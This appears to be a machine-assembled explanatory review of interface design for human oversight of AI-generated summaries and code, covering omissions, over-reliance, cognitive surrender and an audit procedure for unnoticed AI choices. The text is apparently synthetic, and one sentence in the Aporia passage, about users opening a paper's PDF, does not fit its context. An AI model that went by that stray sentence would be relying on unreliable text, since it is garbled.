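# Interfaces that help people judge AI-generated text and code

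## What overseeing AI-written text and code requires

People use generative AI to summarise documents, draft prose and write computer programs, and they usually remain responsible for the results, as a lawyer does for a brief she signs or a programmer for software she releases. Overseeing AI output here means identifying the choices in the output, judging whether they were good, and changing those that were not. How well a person can do this depends partly on her skill and partly on the interface, which is everything on the screen that displays the output and lets her act on it. Interfaces are a subject of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems.

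*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) gives the example of a judge who reads an AI-written summary of a case instead of one by a paralegal. Suppose she is about to sentence a man for driving a getaway car, and page 140 of the 300-page file records a threat against his family. Every sentence in the one-page summary is true, but it omits the threat. The interface lets her accept or reject the summary. She would reject it if she knew about the threat, which she would consider decisive. But the summary gives her no reason to suspect that anything is missing, so she accepts it and passes sentence.

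The case is invented, but judges do use such tools. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% reported having used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 15.5% used AI to review documents. These figures are rough because the response rate was only 22.3%, and there is no way to tell whether AI enthusiasts or sceptics were more likely to reply.

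### Noticing, judging and recovering

Leaving out the threat was an AI choice, meaning anything the system decides on the user's behalf, such as dropping a detail from a summary, preferring a word to its near-synonym or picking an algorithm for a function. Glassman and colleagues argue that a person has to take two steps before she can do anything about a bad choice. She has to notice that the system made it, then judge whether it is correct, fits the situation and is what she wants. She can then recover by rejecting the output, editing it or asking again. The judge in the example never notices the omission, and both of her buttons are for recovery.

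*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed more than 150 recommendations from industry and academic sources into 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners then tried out on 20 popular products. Guideline 8 is to make it easy to dismiss or ignore unwanted AI services, and guideline 9 is to make it easy to "edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong". Both concern affordances, the actions that an interface makes possible for its user. One illustration of guideline 9 is a voice assistant that displays the reminder it has just created, with the words "Tap to Edit" underneath. This works because the user remembers what she asked for and can take in the whole result at a glance. The same button under a digest of a 300-page file would still let her make changes, but she would have nothing in memory to compare the digest with.

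The guidelines partly address the earlier steps. Guideline 2 is to help users understand how often the system may make mistakes, and guideline 11 is to give them access to an explanation of why it behaved as it did. Glassman and colleagues doubt that such measures go far enough. A system's estimate of its own uncertainty can be poorly calibrated and doesn't help when the system is confidently wrong, and an explanation may still leave users without the facts they need to overrule the system. This seems right for the judge, because a note that one summary in fifty contains a mistake would not tell her about the threat. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* itself warns against using the guidelines as a simple checklist and acknowledges that new capabilities may require additional ones.

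People sometimes notice a problem in an automated answer only by luck. Glassman once searched Google for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy and got two extracted answers that differed tenfold. Because they disagreed, she checked the sources and learned that one of the recommendations was only for pregnancies at higher risk of a neural tube defect. When she asked how the chance of fraternal twins varies with the mother's age, two automated answers gave the same rates, between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35, because both took them from the same website. The figures matched the source page but would have given a reader a false belief about twins. They applied to women using assisted reproduction, where doctors often transfer several embryos at once, and the page gave a still higher rate for women under 35, which both answers left out.

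The gulf of evaluation is the effort it takes to tell whether an output serves one's purpose. Glassman and colleagues take the term from a 1986 book edited by Donald Norman and Stephen Draper. For a long summary, that effort is about as great as reading the source document. A reader can read the whole source and check the summary against it from memory, but then the summary has saved her no work.

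An AI-resilient interface narrows this gulf by helping users notice AI choices and giving them enough context to judge those choices and recover from the ones that are wrong for them, ideally with little extra effort. Glassman and colleagues count the context as sufficient when the user could form her own well-informed opinion in parallel with the AI. They also state a stronger requirement, that no further context would change her choice. This is hard to use as a test, since nobody can be sure of passing it without having looked at everything, but it gives designers a goal. More context also means more to read, and they concede that people will give up on a tool that makes them work too hard. Their evidence that a design can meet the ideal is a single display, which greys out the less important words of a document but leaves them legible.

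Users sometimes need context that isn't in a source document. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, discuss Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who in 2024 consulted chatbots about whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A chat window shows one answer from one model, but the process that generates it is partly random and the same question may produce a different answer next time, so Newsom needed to know how much the answers vary to judge the one he got. In a later case, he collected several outputs from several models himself and looked for what they had in common, which a different interface could have done for him.

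### How a summary can mislead

Glassman and colleagues separate three kinds of error in summaries. An omission leaves out something the reader needed, as with the threat in the getaway case. A hallucination adds something that the source does not contain. In one example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests of language models on judicial work in Korea, a summary of a ruling on a person's capacity to make decisions turned the court's reasoning into something like a fixed IQ threshold. A misrepresentation keeps the subject matter but changes its meaning through rewording or lost context. For example, a summary that changes "hereby assign" in a contract to "agree to assign" turns a transfer of rights into a promise to transfer them.

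Omissions ought to be the hardest errors to catch. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) notes that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a legal database, but nothing in a text shows what it leaves out. He concludes that reviewing the output cannot uncover an omission even in principle, and that the lawyer would have to redo the work. This is hard to dispute if the reader has only the text, but readers also bring their own knowledge. A judge who has sentenced many getaway drivers, for example, may wonder why a summary doesn't mention motive.

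There is little evidence on how many errors people actually catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. This suggests that people can miss errors even when they are in plain view, though the result may not carry over from short patient messages to a 300-page case file, where the reader's own knowledge covers less of the material.

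One remedy is to have a second AI system check the first. Glassman and colleagues accept that this may help users catch more problems, but object that users must then worry about the checker's choices too. Results from 2026 give this objection some support. In *TriBench-Ko*, the language model A.X 3.1 Light accepted the summary with the invented IQ threshold. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that AI judges reviewing AI-written clinical notes are much worse at spotting what is missing than at checking what is there. Five types of fixes, including rewording the prompt and taking more votes, failed to make the detection of omissions usable on a single note, though others might still work.

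### What better models can and cannot settle

Some readers welcome an omission that would seriously mislead others, so Glassman and colleagues also sort bad AI choices by what makes them bad. Some choices are objectively wrong, like an invented precedent or a function that returns the wrong total. Others are wrong for the context, like the twin rates, which were accurate for patients of fertility clinics but misleading for anyone asking about pregnancy in general. There are also choices the user merely dislikes, such as a correct and suitable paragraph in a tone she would never use.

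Better models make fewer objective errors because developers can train and measure them against facts, sources and tests that a program must pass. There is no such external standard for context and taste. Whether a choice suits a particular user depends on her goals, her values, what she already knows and how much risk she will accept, and the system can observe these only in part. She can write some of them down, but not what she hasn't yet worked out. In writing, for instance, no next sentence is objectively correct, and an author may discover what she wants to say only after rejecting two or three versions of it. Glassman and colleagues make this point when they claim that there is often no "best" AI choice.

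A better model may guess more accurately what a judge will find material, since it could learn from her past opinions or question her before it starts. Models can therefore fit their work to its context better wherever somebody has recorded that context. But the decisive fact in a file is often one that the judge would not have thought to mention or ask for. Even a very good guess about her wishes is a choice made by the AI, so she still needs a way to see it and overrule it.

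Glassman and colleagues raise a more awkward possibility, that a user may make things worse by overruling an AI choice that is closer to what she would want after thinking the matter through than to what she wants today. They do not settle how hard a system should push its choice when this happens. They would count it a success if seeing the system's choices and the alternatives led her to the better view on her own, and they note that a system that pushes its choice may also be confidently wrong.

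### The case of code

When Glassman and colleagues examined code generation in 2024, they found gaps in programmers' oversight, even though programmers seem better placed than the judge. A programmer sees every line of a suggestion, has the surrounding program in front of her, knows roughly what she is trying to build, and can decline the code. But she may accept plausible-looking code without much thought, or read it closely and still miss a bug. She may also accept code that works but is slow, and never learn that a faster method existed because she would have had to look for alternatives herself.

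Those remarks were about suggestions that a person could read in one sitting. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and makes changes across a code base over many steps. Programmers often see its work as a diff, a view of the lines added and removed. A diff shows every edit, but it shares the summary's weakness because it omits any file that the agent should have changed and didn't.

### Reliance, and what the law asks

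Researchers use the term "reliance" for the behaviour of acting on a tool's output. Following earlier work on automation, Williams distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude towards the tool. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong or unsuitable, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is correct and useful. Appropriate reliance is accepting good output and rejecting bad output, case by case. Measuring it requires both the rate at which users accept correct output and the rate at which they catch incorrect output, because either rate alone can be misleading. If 90 of 100 summaries are sound, a user who accepts them all is right 90 times but catches none of the bad ones, while a user who rejects them all catches every bad summary but discards 90 good ones.

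*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, with suitable interface tools. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or more than it deserves. These duties are not yet in force. After amendments this July, they are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include assisting judges with facts and law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It is less clear whether the judge's summariser would count as high-risk. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a list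 of worked examples, places a tool that only transcribes hearings outside the high-risk class, but says the answer "could be different" if an AI system also summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments.

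## How AI help with reading and writing leads to over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is closer to a choice than to the unavoidable mental shortcuts often used to explain automation bias. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, though not always consciously. For example, they rarely use a suggested reply for an important email to their boss, because an unprofessional answer could do them a good deal of harm.

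A check pays off only if the output is wrong, the check finds the error and the error would have done harm. One can therefore write the comparison as

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the probability that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check in time and effort. The left side is the loss that a user can expect to avoid by checking, and she should check when it is larger than *c*. But she has to go by her own estimates. Much of the trouble with AI help is that it makes errors look rarer than they are or leaves the user worse at finding them.

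### The effort of checking

Most experiments did not find that explanations reduce over-reliance, though researchers had expected a faulty explanation to alert the reader to a faulty answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed estimates for the separate ingredients, which are no easier to verify than the total.

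They tested their account on mazes, in five experiments with 731 participants. A simulated AI proposed an exit, with or without an explanation, and was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, the explanations made no difference. In hard mazes, where solving the maze alone took far more effort than following the explanation, people with an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the proposed exit. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money. This is good evidence that people respond to both the effort of checking an answer and the reward for getting it right. However, the participants had the whole maze in front of them, whereas a person reading a summary usually has to find the evidence.

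Programmers make the same comparison when they review a coding agent's diff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a diff as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, and argues that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. They often do feel remote, because the defect may surface months later and on a colleague's shift.

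### Fluent answers and false confidence

A reader who can't tell how likely an answer is to be wrong may judge it by its appearance. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) draws on the heuristic-systematic model, an older psychological theory, to suggest that fluent language and an authoritative tone act as cues to accept a text without examining it. These cues are somewhat useful with human authors, who seldom write fluently about subjects they know nothing about, but a language model can write just as fluently when it has the facts wrong.

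In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether people still admit to not knowing something when an AI always has an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared unrequested, and participants who saw it declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those without AI.

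In the experiment that measured confidence, the AI also raised people's average confidence from about 30 points to 76, while lowering their share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. When participants won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, those with AI asked for its advice less often, and their share of correct answers was 17% instead of 10%. But they still declined only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% for people without AI who had the same incentives.

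Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that this can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that, and it wasn't foolish to start out trusting the AI, since GPT-5.5 and two other recent models frequently got all but the hardest question right. With ten cents to win or lose, it pays to answer whenever one is more than 50% sure, and the people with AI who were playing for money reported an average confidence of about 74. If their ratings are anything like probabilities, it made sense for them to answer, and their mistake was believing the AI. It is unclear how much of that belief came from the advice's fluency, because the experiments compared advice with no advice, not polished advice with clumsy advice.

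### Seeing an answer before forming one's own

Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first answer. A person who reads an AI draft before forming her own view tends to start from the draft and adjust it, and may never reach the answer she would have found alone. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how wrong AI answers affect people's answers to puzzles that have a tempting wrong solution. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

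In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

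People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though these figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. So some people who would have solved a puzzle alone failed to solve it with the chatbot. People with the chatbot were also more confident on average (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

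Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a tool a well-defined task, as people do with a calculator. The results fit that description but don't prove it, because someone who thought about the chatbot's rationale and was misled by it would produce the same data as someone who just copied the answer. Participants who said they trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. Both findings are correlations, since researchers can't assign participants a level of trust or intelligence.

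A later experiment with 450 people tested whether better incentives would reduce over-reliance. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the group without money or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. This supports the cost-benefit account, because people were more selective when they were rewarded for accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback caused the difference. The chatbot's wrong answers still harmed the performance of the group with incentives, which solved 64.2% of puzzles unaided and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong. That gap was about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the other group.

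### From doing to supervising

Someone who writes her own summary has to work through the source, and she notices things along the way. If an AI writes it, she has to supervise instead, looking for mistakes in material she hasn't worked through. Her chance of finding an error (*d* in the comparison) is likely to be lower.

Experience in supervising AI does not always protect people from over-relying on it. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment at the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use in admissions. Human proctors review recordings of the exam along with alerts from AI detectors, one of which looks for "copy-typing", where a test taker types out a text he is reading instead of composing his own. The researchers attached fake copy-typing alerts to recordings of honest test takers and mixed them into the proctors' ordinary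 work. The proctors upheld half of the fake alerts, even though they were experienced and consistently scored above 90% on accuracy checks.

The company then told its proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. Their rejection rate rose to 71% for fake alerts and from 9% to 13% for genuine ones. The researchers ran the two studies one after the other, without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed. Lee also warns that developers reinforce a model's unchecked mistakes when they treat careless approvals as correct and train the model on them.

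*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) varied how much AI help students could get with a short essay. Eight students had no AI, eight could send a chatbot up to three prompts, and eight could send as many as they liked. The students with unlimited access took the longest, averaging 30.4 minutes compared with 22.5 for those without AI, but essay quality did not differ measurably between the groups. The unlimited group used 36% of its prompts for minor revisions such as rephrasing and synonyms, while the limited group used 35% of its prompts for major revisions. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access.

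With only eight students per group, the pilot could detect only very large differences. The chatbot in the limited group also gave short replies with general guidance, so the cap on prompts may not be what mattered. The pilot suggests that writers feel more responsible for a text when they use the tool but do the drafting themselves. It doesn't show that they judge the tool's suggestions better, because it didn't test whether students caught errors.

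### Skills that go unused

Checking a piece of work takes much the same skill as doing it. A person who stops practising may therefore take longer to check an output, which raises *c*, and find fewer errors, which lowers *d*. Accepting the next output would then be even more tempting.

Shaw and Nave, citing research by Budzyń and colleagues on endoscopy (examining the body with an internal camera), report that physicians who repeatedly defer to an AI's recommendations can become worse at diagnosing without it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Fan and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' essays in the short term without a corresponding gain in knowledge they could apply elsewhere. The students failed to learn rather than losing a skill they had, but a student who never learns to structure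 an argument will be no better able to notice a badly structured one. Neither finding is about how well people catch AI errors, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that weaker skills lead to poorer checking.

### Signs that a user is over-relying

Over-reliance is hard to see in a finished document because a reader must first know which parts are wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of it in mouse and keyboard activity. With a GPT-4 chatbot to help, their 77 participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, misstate 11 facts from the article and make 20 false claims about the trip. They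 scored each participant on how much this misinformation affected the final work. Software then sorted 10- to 60-second stretches of activity into recurring patterns, which the researchers compared with the scores.

| Activity | Participants who over-relied more | Participants who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text |
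| Starting (article and trip) | Did not show the careful early reading of the other group | Read the task closely before turning to the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot (quiz) | Went back to its answer for each item they ranked | Read its answer, then finished the ranking on their own |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled to prominent parts of the page and pasted long passages | Went to specific places and rewrote them |
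| Hesitating (quiz) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then adopted its answer | No distinct pattern |

These are correlations. Reading the task first may help people catch errors, or careful people may do both. The pattern of hesitation comes from only nine participants and may partly reflect the set-up, because the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors. Asking a follow-up question is normally a reasonable way to check an answer, but here it only produced a convincing justification. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot, and the time limits made it hard to finish without one, which may have pushed everyone towards copying. An interface could still use such signs to decide when to prompt a user to look again, but it could not treat them as proof of over-reliance, since pasting a correct paragraph unchanged is appropriate reliance.

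Over-reliance looks less common when users describe their own habits. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at one US university and sorted them into four types by how they said they relied on AI for writing. Only 4.5% were "Dependent", meaning they let the AI displace their own thinking. This is compatible with Shaw and Nave's finding that participants followed four out of five wrong answers when they consulted the chatbot. The survey recorded what students believe about their general habits, and people can't report errors they never noticed. Questionnaires of this kind can also mislead about writing outcomes. Hossain found that the students who used AI most thoughtfully scored lowest on these, because the questions were about what they had achieved with AI, not how well they wrote.

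### When accepting without checking is reasonable

When the output is nearly always right, checking all of it seems like a waste of time, and sometimes it is. Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that outperforms people may be the best policy. Suppose one AI summary in 200 leaves out something important, and a 15-minute check finds half of these omissions. A reader would then spend 100 hours on checks, on average, for every omission she found. That is far too long for the notes of routine meetings, and she does better to accept them all, with the occasional gap. But the 100 hours are well spent on files like the getaway driver's, where an omission could send a man to prison for years.

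A worker can over-rely on AI without any bias or false belief about it if she bears only part of the loss from her mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such a worker, who is perfectly rational. In its illustrative figures, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her institution, and the institution gives her effort 30% of the weight she does. Suppose a check would take 1.5 units of effort, including any rework, and raise the chance of success by ten percentage points. Her expected gain would be 1.4 units, less than the effort, so she would sensibly skip the check. The institution would expect to gain 2.6 units and count her effort as only 0.45, so it would want her to check. Her choice is reasonable for her but counts as over-reliance from the point of view of the people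 who depend on her work.

The case for accepting the output also assumes that the user knows roughly how often it is wrong, and a low error rate can mislead her. Lee reports that the copy-typing detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags about one honest session in a hundred. If only one test taker in a hundred copy-typed, a proctor who upheld every alert would accuse an innocent person about half the time, even if the detector caught every copy-typist, because honest sessions are so much more common.

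Users seldom get the feedback that would correct such an estimate. Shaw and Nave's motivated participants learned after every puzzle whether they had been right, but a judge who never hears about the threat on page 140 will count that summary as another good one and trust the next a little more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models the time people spend checking AI output, implies that a worker loses more by underestimating a system's error rate than by overestimating it by the same factor. It cites an experiment whose designers deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the AI handled badly. Consultants with the AI finished faster than those without it but were wrong more often.

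Better AI systems may not reduce the number of errors that reach the final work. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that workers who know the true error rate will check less as errors become rarer, so above a certain threshold the same proportion gets through and the improvement mainly saves time. Making output easier to verify, with sources, tests or diffs, should reduce both errors and total time. Nobody has yet confirmed these predictions, but they agree with the maze experiments, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers once checking took less effort.

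## Finding the AI choices that users cannot notice or judge

Before a designer can make AI output easier to check, she has to know which AI choices its users are missing. She can't simply ask them, because people can only report the choices they noticed. She can instead audit the interface in five steps:

1. List the choices that the system makes on the user's behalf.
2. Ask whether the user can see each choice, and whether she will notice it, understand it, recognise it as a choice and bother to consider it.
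3. List the context she would need to judge it.
4. Estimate how much effort it would take her to get that context.
5. Rank the gaps by the harm that an unnoticed error would do.

The questions in step 2 and the idea of sufficient context behind step 3 come from Glassman and colleagues, who also want that context to require little effort from the user. They review six kinds of AI tool, from recommender systems to machine translation, and ask whether users can notice and judge each tool's choices, but they don't set out a procedure. The order of the steps, the separate estimate of effort and the ranking by harm are additions to their work.

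### Listing the choices

The list has to include small details, because AI systems make the most decisions at that level. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They split each conversation into requirements, the smallest conditions the result had to satisfy (such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel itinerary), and traced whether the user or the chatbot had introduced each one. The chatbots made only 11–26% of the contributions that shaped the goals, but their share grew as the goals became more specific. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

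Some choices that look like the user's own began with the AI. Kim and colleagues sorted a small sample of requirements by hand. They found that when a chatbot had influenced a requirement the user stated, the user was usually reacting to something the chatbot had produced. For example, a user who asks for a shorter second paragraph may never have considered whether the text needed that paragraph.

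After seeing this kind of analysis of their own conversations, ten users changed their ratings of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale. They may have learned something true about their work, or they may have partly deferred to the tool. An AI model does the analysis, and some of its attributions will be wrong, although its accuracy was above 90% in manual checks.

A system can also reveal its choices by asking the user about them before it acts. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built Aporia, a tool that presents design decisions to the programmer as yes/no questions and keeps the answers in an editable list. Fourteen programmers each did one task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, a coding agent that writes a plan for the programmer to approve. Both tools used the same underlying model. Afterwards, the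 programmers described the rules their programs enforced, without looking at the code. On average, 12.1% of the rules they described after using Claude Code contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% after using Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the PDF of any paper.

The programs also enforced rules that participants didn't mention at all, an average of 2.57 with Claude Code and 1.71 with Aporia. This is the study's closest measure of unnoticed choices, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The questions clearly reduced programmers' false beliefs about their code, and nine participants said Aporia raised points they hadn't thought of. But the study doesn't establish that participants overlooked fewer choices overall with Aporia.

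### Five ways to miss a choice

The questions in step 2 correspond to five classes of unnoticed choice. It is worth telling them apart because they need different repairs.

Some of an AI's choices are hidden from its users. A user can see and delete an advert that a spam filter lets through, but she won't see a job offer it removes unless she thinks to look in the spam folder. Even then, she may have more than one folder to check. Glassman and Kummerfeld, for example, both forward mail between accounts, and the forwarding account keeps whatever it has labelled as spam. An interface can make such a choice visible only by showing what was left out. Glassman and colleagues cite a film recommender that let users adjust its ranking and listed the films that each adjustment added or removed. Its users preferred the recommendations they got this way.

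Other choices are visible but overlooked. People often fail to see things they aren't attending to, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the classic demonstration, about half of the people watching students pass a ball missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked among them. A lawyer checking the dates and sums in an AI-edited contract could just as easily miss a "shall" that has become "will". Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) mention these two words in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* as an example of a minor rewording that can have significant legal implications. Highlighting the changed word would probably fix this.

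A user may notice that something has changed without understanding what. Analysts who want an overview of a large collection of documents often use a map on which each document is a dot and similar documents should lie close together. If an analyst changes a setting, all the dots may move. To understand the change, she would have to remember where the dots were before and which document each one stood for. She can hover over a dot to read its document, but only one at a time. Glassman and colleagues compare this to the card game in which players turn over single cards to find matching pairs. The analyst needs to see the old arrangement next to the new one, with enough of the text to tell why documents moved.

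People can also read and understand a decision without recognising it as a choice. Kasibatla and colleagues imagine a programmer who asks an agent to control who can see the papers submitted to a conference. He reads in the agent's plan that authors will not learn who reviewed their work, and he approves it. He doesn't notice that reviewers will still see the authors' names, or that this was something to decide. Glassman and colleagues explain such cases with variation theory, a theory of learning in which people discern a feature only after seeing it vary. For example, someone who had only ever seen one colour would have no concept of colour. Nielsen and colleagues similarly criticise chat windows for delivering one final answer and hiding the variation behind it. An interface can make the choice visible by showing at least one alternative.

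Finally, users ignore some choices they can see. Most people know that terms and conditions contain decisions that affect them, but scroll past anyway. One of the programmers using Claude Code admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Showing users more will not help much with this problem. Users are more likely to consider these choices if checking takes less work or if they have more to lose.

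### How much context is enough

Glassman and colleagues' stricter test of sufficient context, that nothing further would change the user's decision, is easier to examine as a formula. If *D*(*C*) is the decision that she would make with context *C*, the context passes the strict test when

*D*(*C* + *E*) = *D*(*C*)

for every further body of facts *E*.

No designer can check every *E*, since many of the relevant facts aren't in the source document or are known only to the user. A decision may also change back as more facts are added. A woman who learns that a twin rate comes from fertility clinics should stop applying it to herself, but if she then decides to have fertility treatment, it becomes relevant again. Testing more facts can therefore prove that the context was insufficient, if one of them changes the decision, but it can't prove that the context was sufficient.

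The test is still useful for finding gaps. A designer can ask which missing facts would be most likely to change a user's mind and make sure the interface shows them. For a statistic, these facts usually include whom it describes, when it was measured and what to compare it with.

The estimate of effort in step 4 should include whether anything on the screen would prompt the user to look, as well as the number of clicks. A fact on a linked page is only one click away, but a user who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to open the page.

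For the ranking in step 5, a rough score for each gap is

*q* × *m* × *L*

where *q* is the probability that the choice is wrong for the user, *m* the probability that she misses the error, and *L* the loss if she does. Suppose a summariser gets the tone wrong in one summary out of five, readers miss this one time in ten, and the loss is 1 unit. The score is 0.02. If it leaves out a decisive fact in one summary out of 200, readers miss the omission nine times in ten, and the loss is 1,000 units, the score is 4.5. The omission is 40 times rarer than the bad tone but should come far higher on the list. Designers will often have to guess these numbers, but a difference this large doesn't depend on guessing them well.

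### Auditing two searches

When Glassman searched for twin rates, an AI-written answer and an extracted one gave the same misleading figures. The procedure can find at least three choices that mattered in the systems behind these answers. The table lists those choices in order of harm.

| AI choice | Why a user may miss it | Context she needs | Effort to get it | Harm if she misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
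| Giving rates for assisted reproduction without saying so | Hidden | The rates describe fertility patients, who often receive several embryos at once | Open the source page and read around the quoted figures | She takes the rates to apply to pregnancy in general |
| Leaving out the rate for women under 35 | Hidden | That rate is higher than all the others | The same | She assumes a low rate for younger women and sees a rise with age that the data do not contain |
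| Taking both answers from one web page | Visible but easily overlooked | The two answers name the same website | Compare the names on the results page | She mistakes repetition for independent confirmation |

The first choice ranks highest because it changes the meaning of every figure, and adding a few words, such as "among women using assisted reproduction", would have fixed it. The third does little direct harm, but it makes the other two harder to notice, because a reader who thinks two sources agree has less reason to open either.

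Glassman found the rates surprisingly high, but they fitted her vague memory that older mothers have twins more often. That is true of natural pregnancies, and the AI-written answer cited another source for that claim. She discovered the problem only because she opened the page and her browser scrolled to the quoted figures and highlighted them, close to the missing context. Glassman and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the page may have contained other relevant facts she never saw.

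Her folate search went better because the two answers differed tenfold, which gave her a reason to open both sources. One dose was only for higher-risk pregnancies, a distinction she hadn't known to ask about. The other quotation gave a dose of 400 micrograms, but the surrounding text showed only that this had been the recommendation in 1992. Without the disagreement, a reader could have accepted either answer and missed its context.

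Glassman was lucky that the two systems had picked different sources. A search engine could produce the same effect deliberately by showing answers from independent sources side by side and marking those that share a source. This method would fail when all the sources leave out the same fact, and users might overlook a smaller disagreement.

More recent search results have had similar gaps. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) describes a Guardian investigation that found Google's AI summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that the ranges depend on factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. The summaries then disappeared for some of these searches, but slightly different wordings still produced them at first. Google replied that its clinicians had looked at the examples and judged that much of the information was accurate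 and backed by reliable websites. The same defence would apply to the twin rates, which matched their source exactly.

This also limits what we can learn by checking claims against their sources. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support in the cited source. The twin rates would have passed such a check, so the share of claims that mislead readers could be higher.

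### Confidence scores, explanations and AI checkers

Designers often try to close these gaps by adding more AI output, such as a confidence score, an explanation or a second system's verdict on the first. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested all three at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and rates whether a sentence is accurate, and tried it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. To measure its confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence and counted how many of the usable verdicts matched the most common one.

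The confidence score was useful for deciding which sentences people should check. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. But by these figures, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences where its confidence was above 62%, so more than half of its errors would never have reached a human rater.

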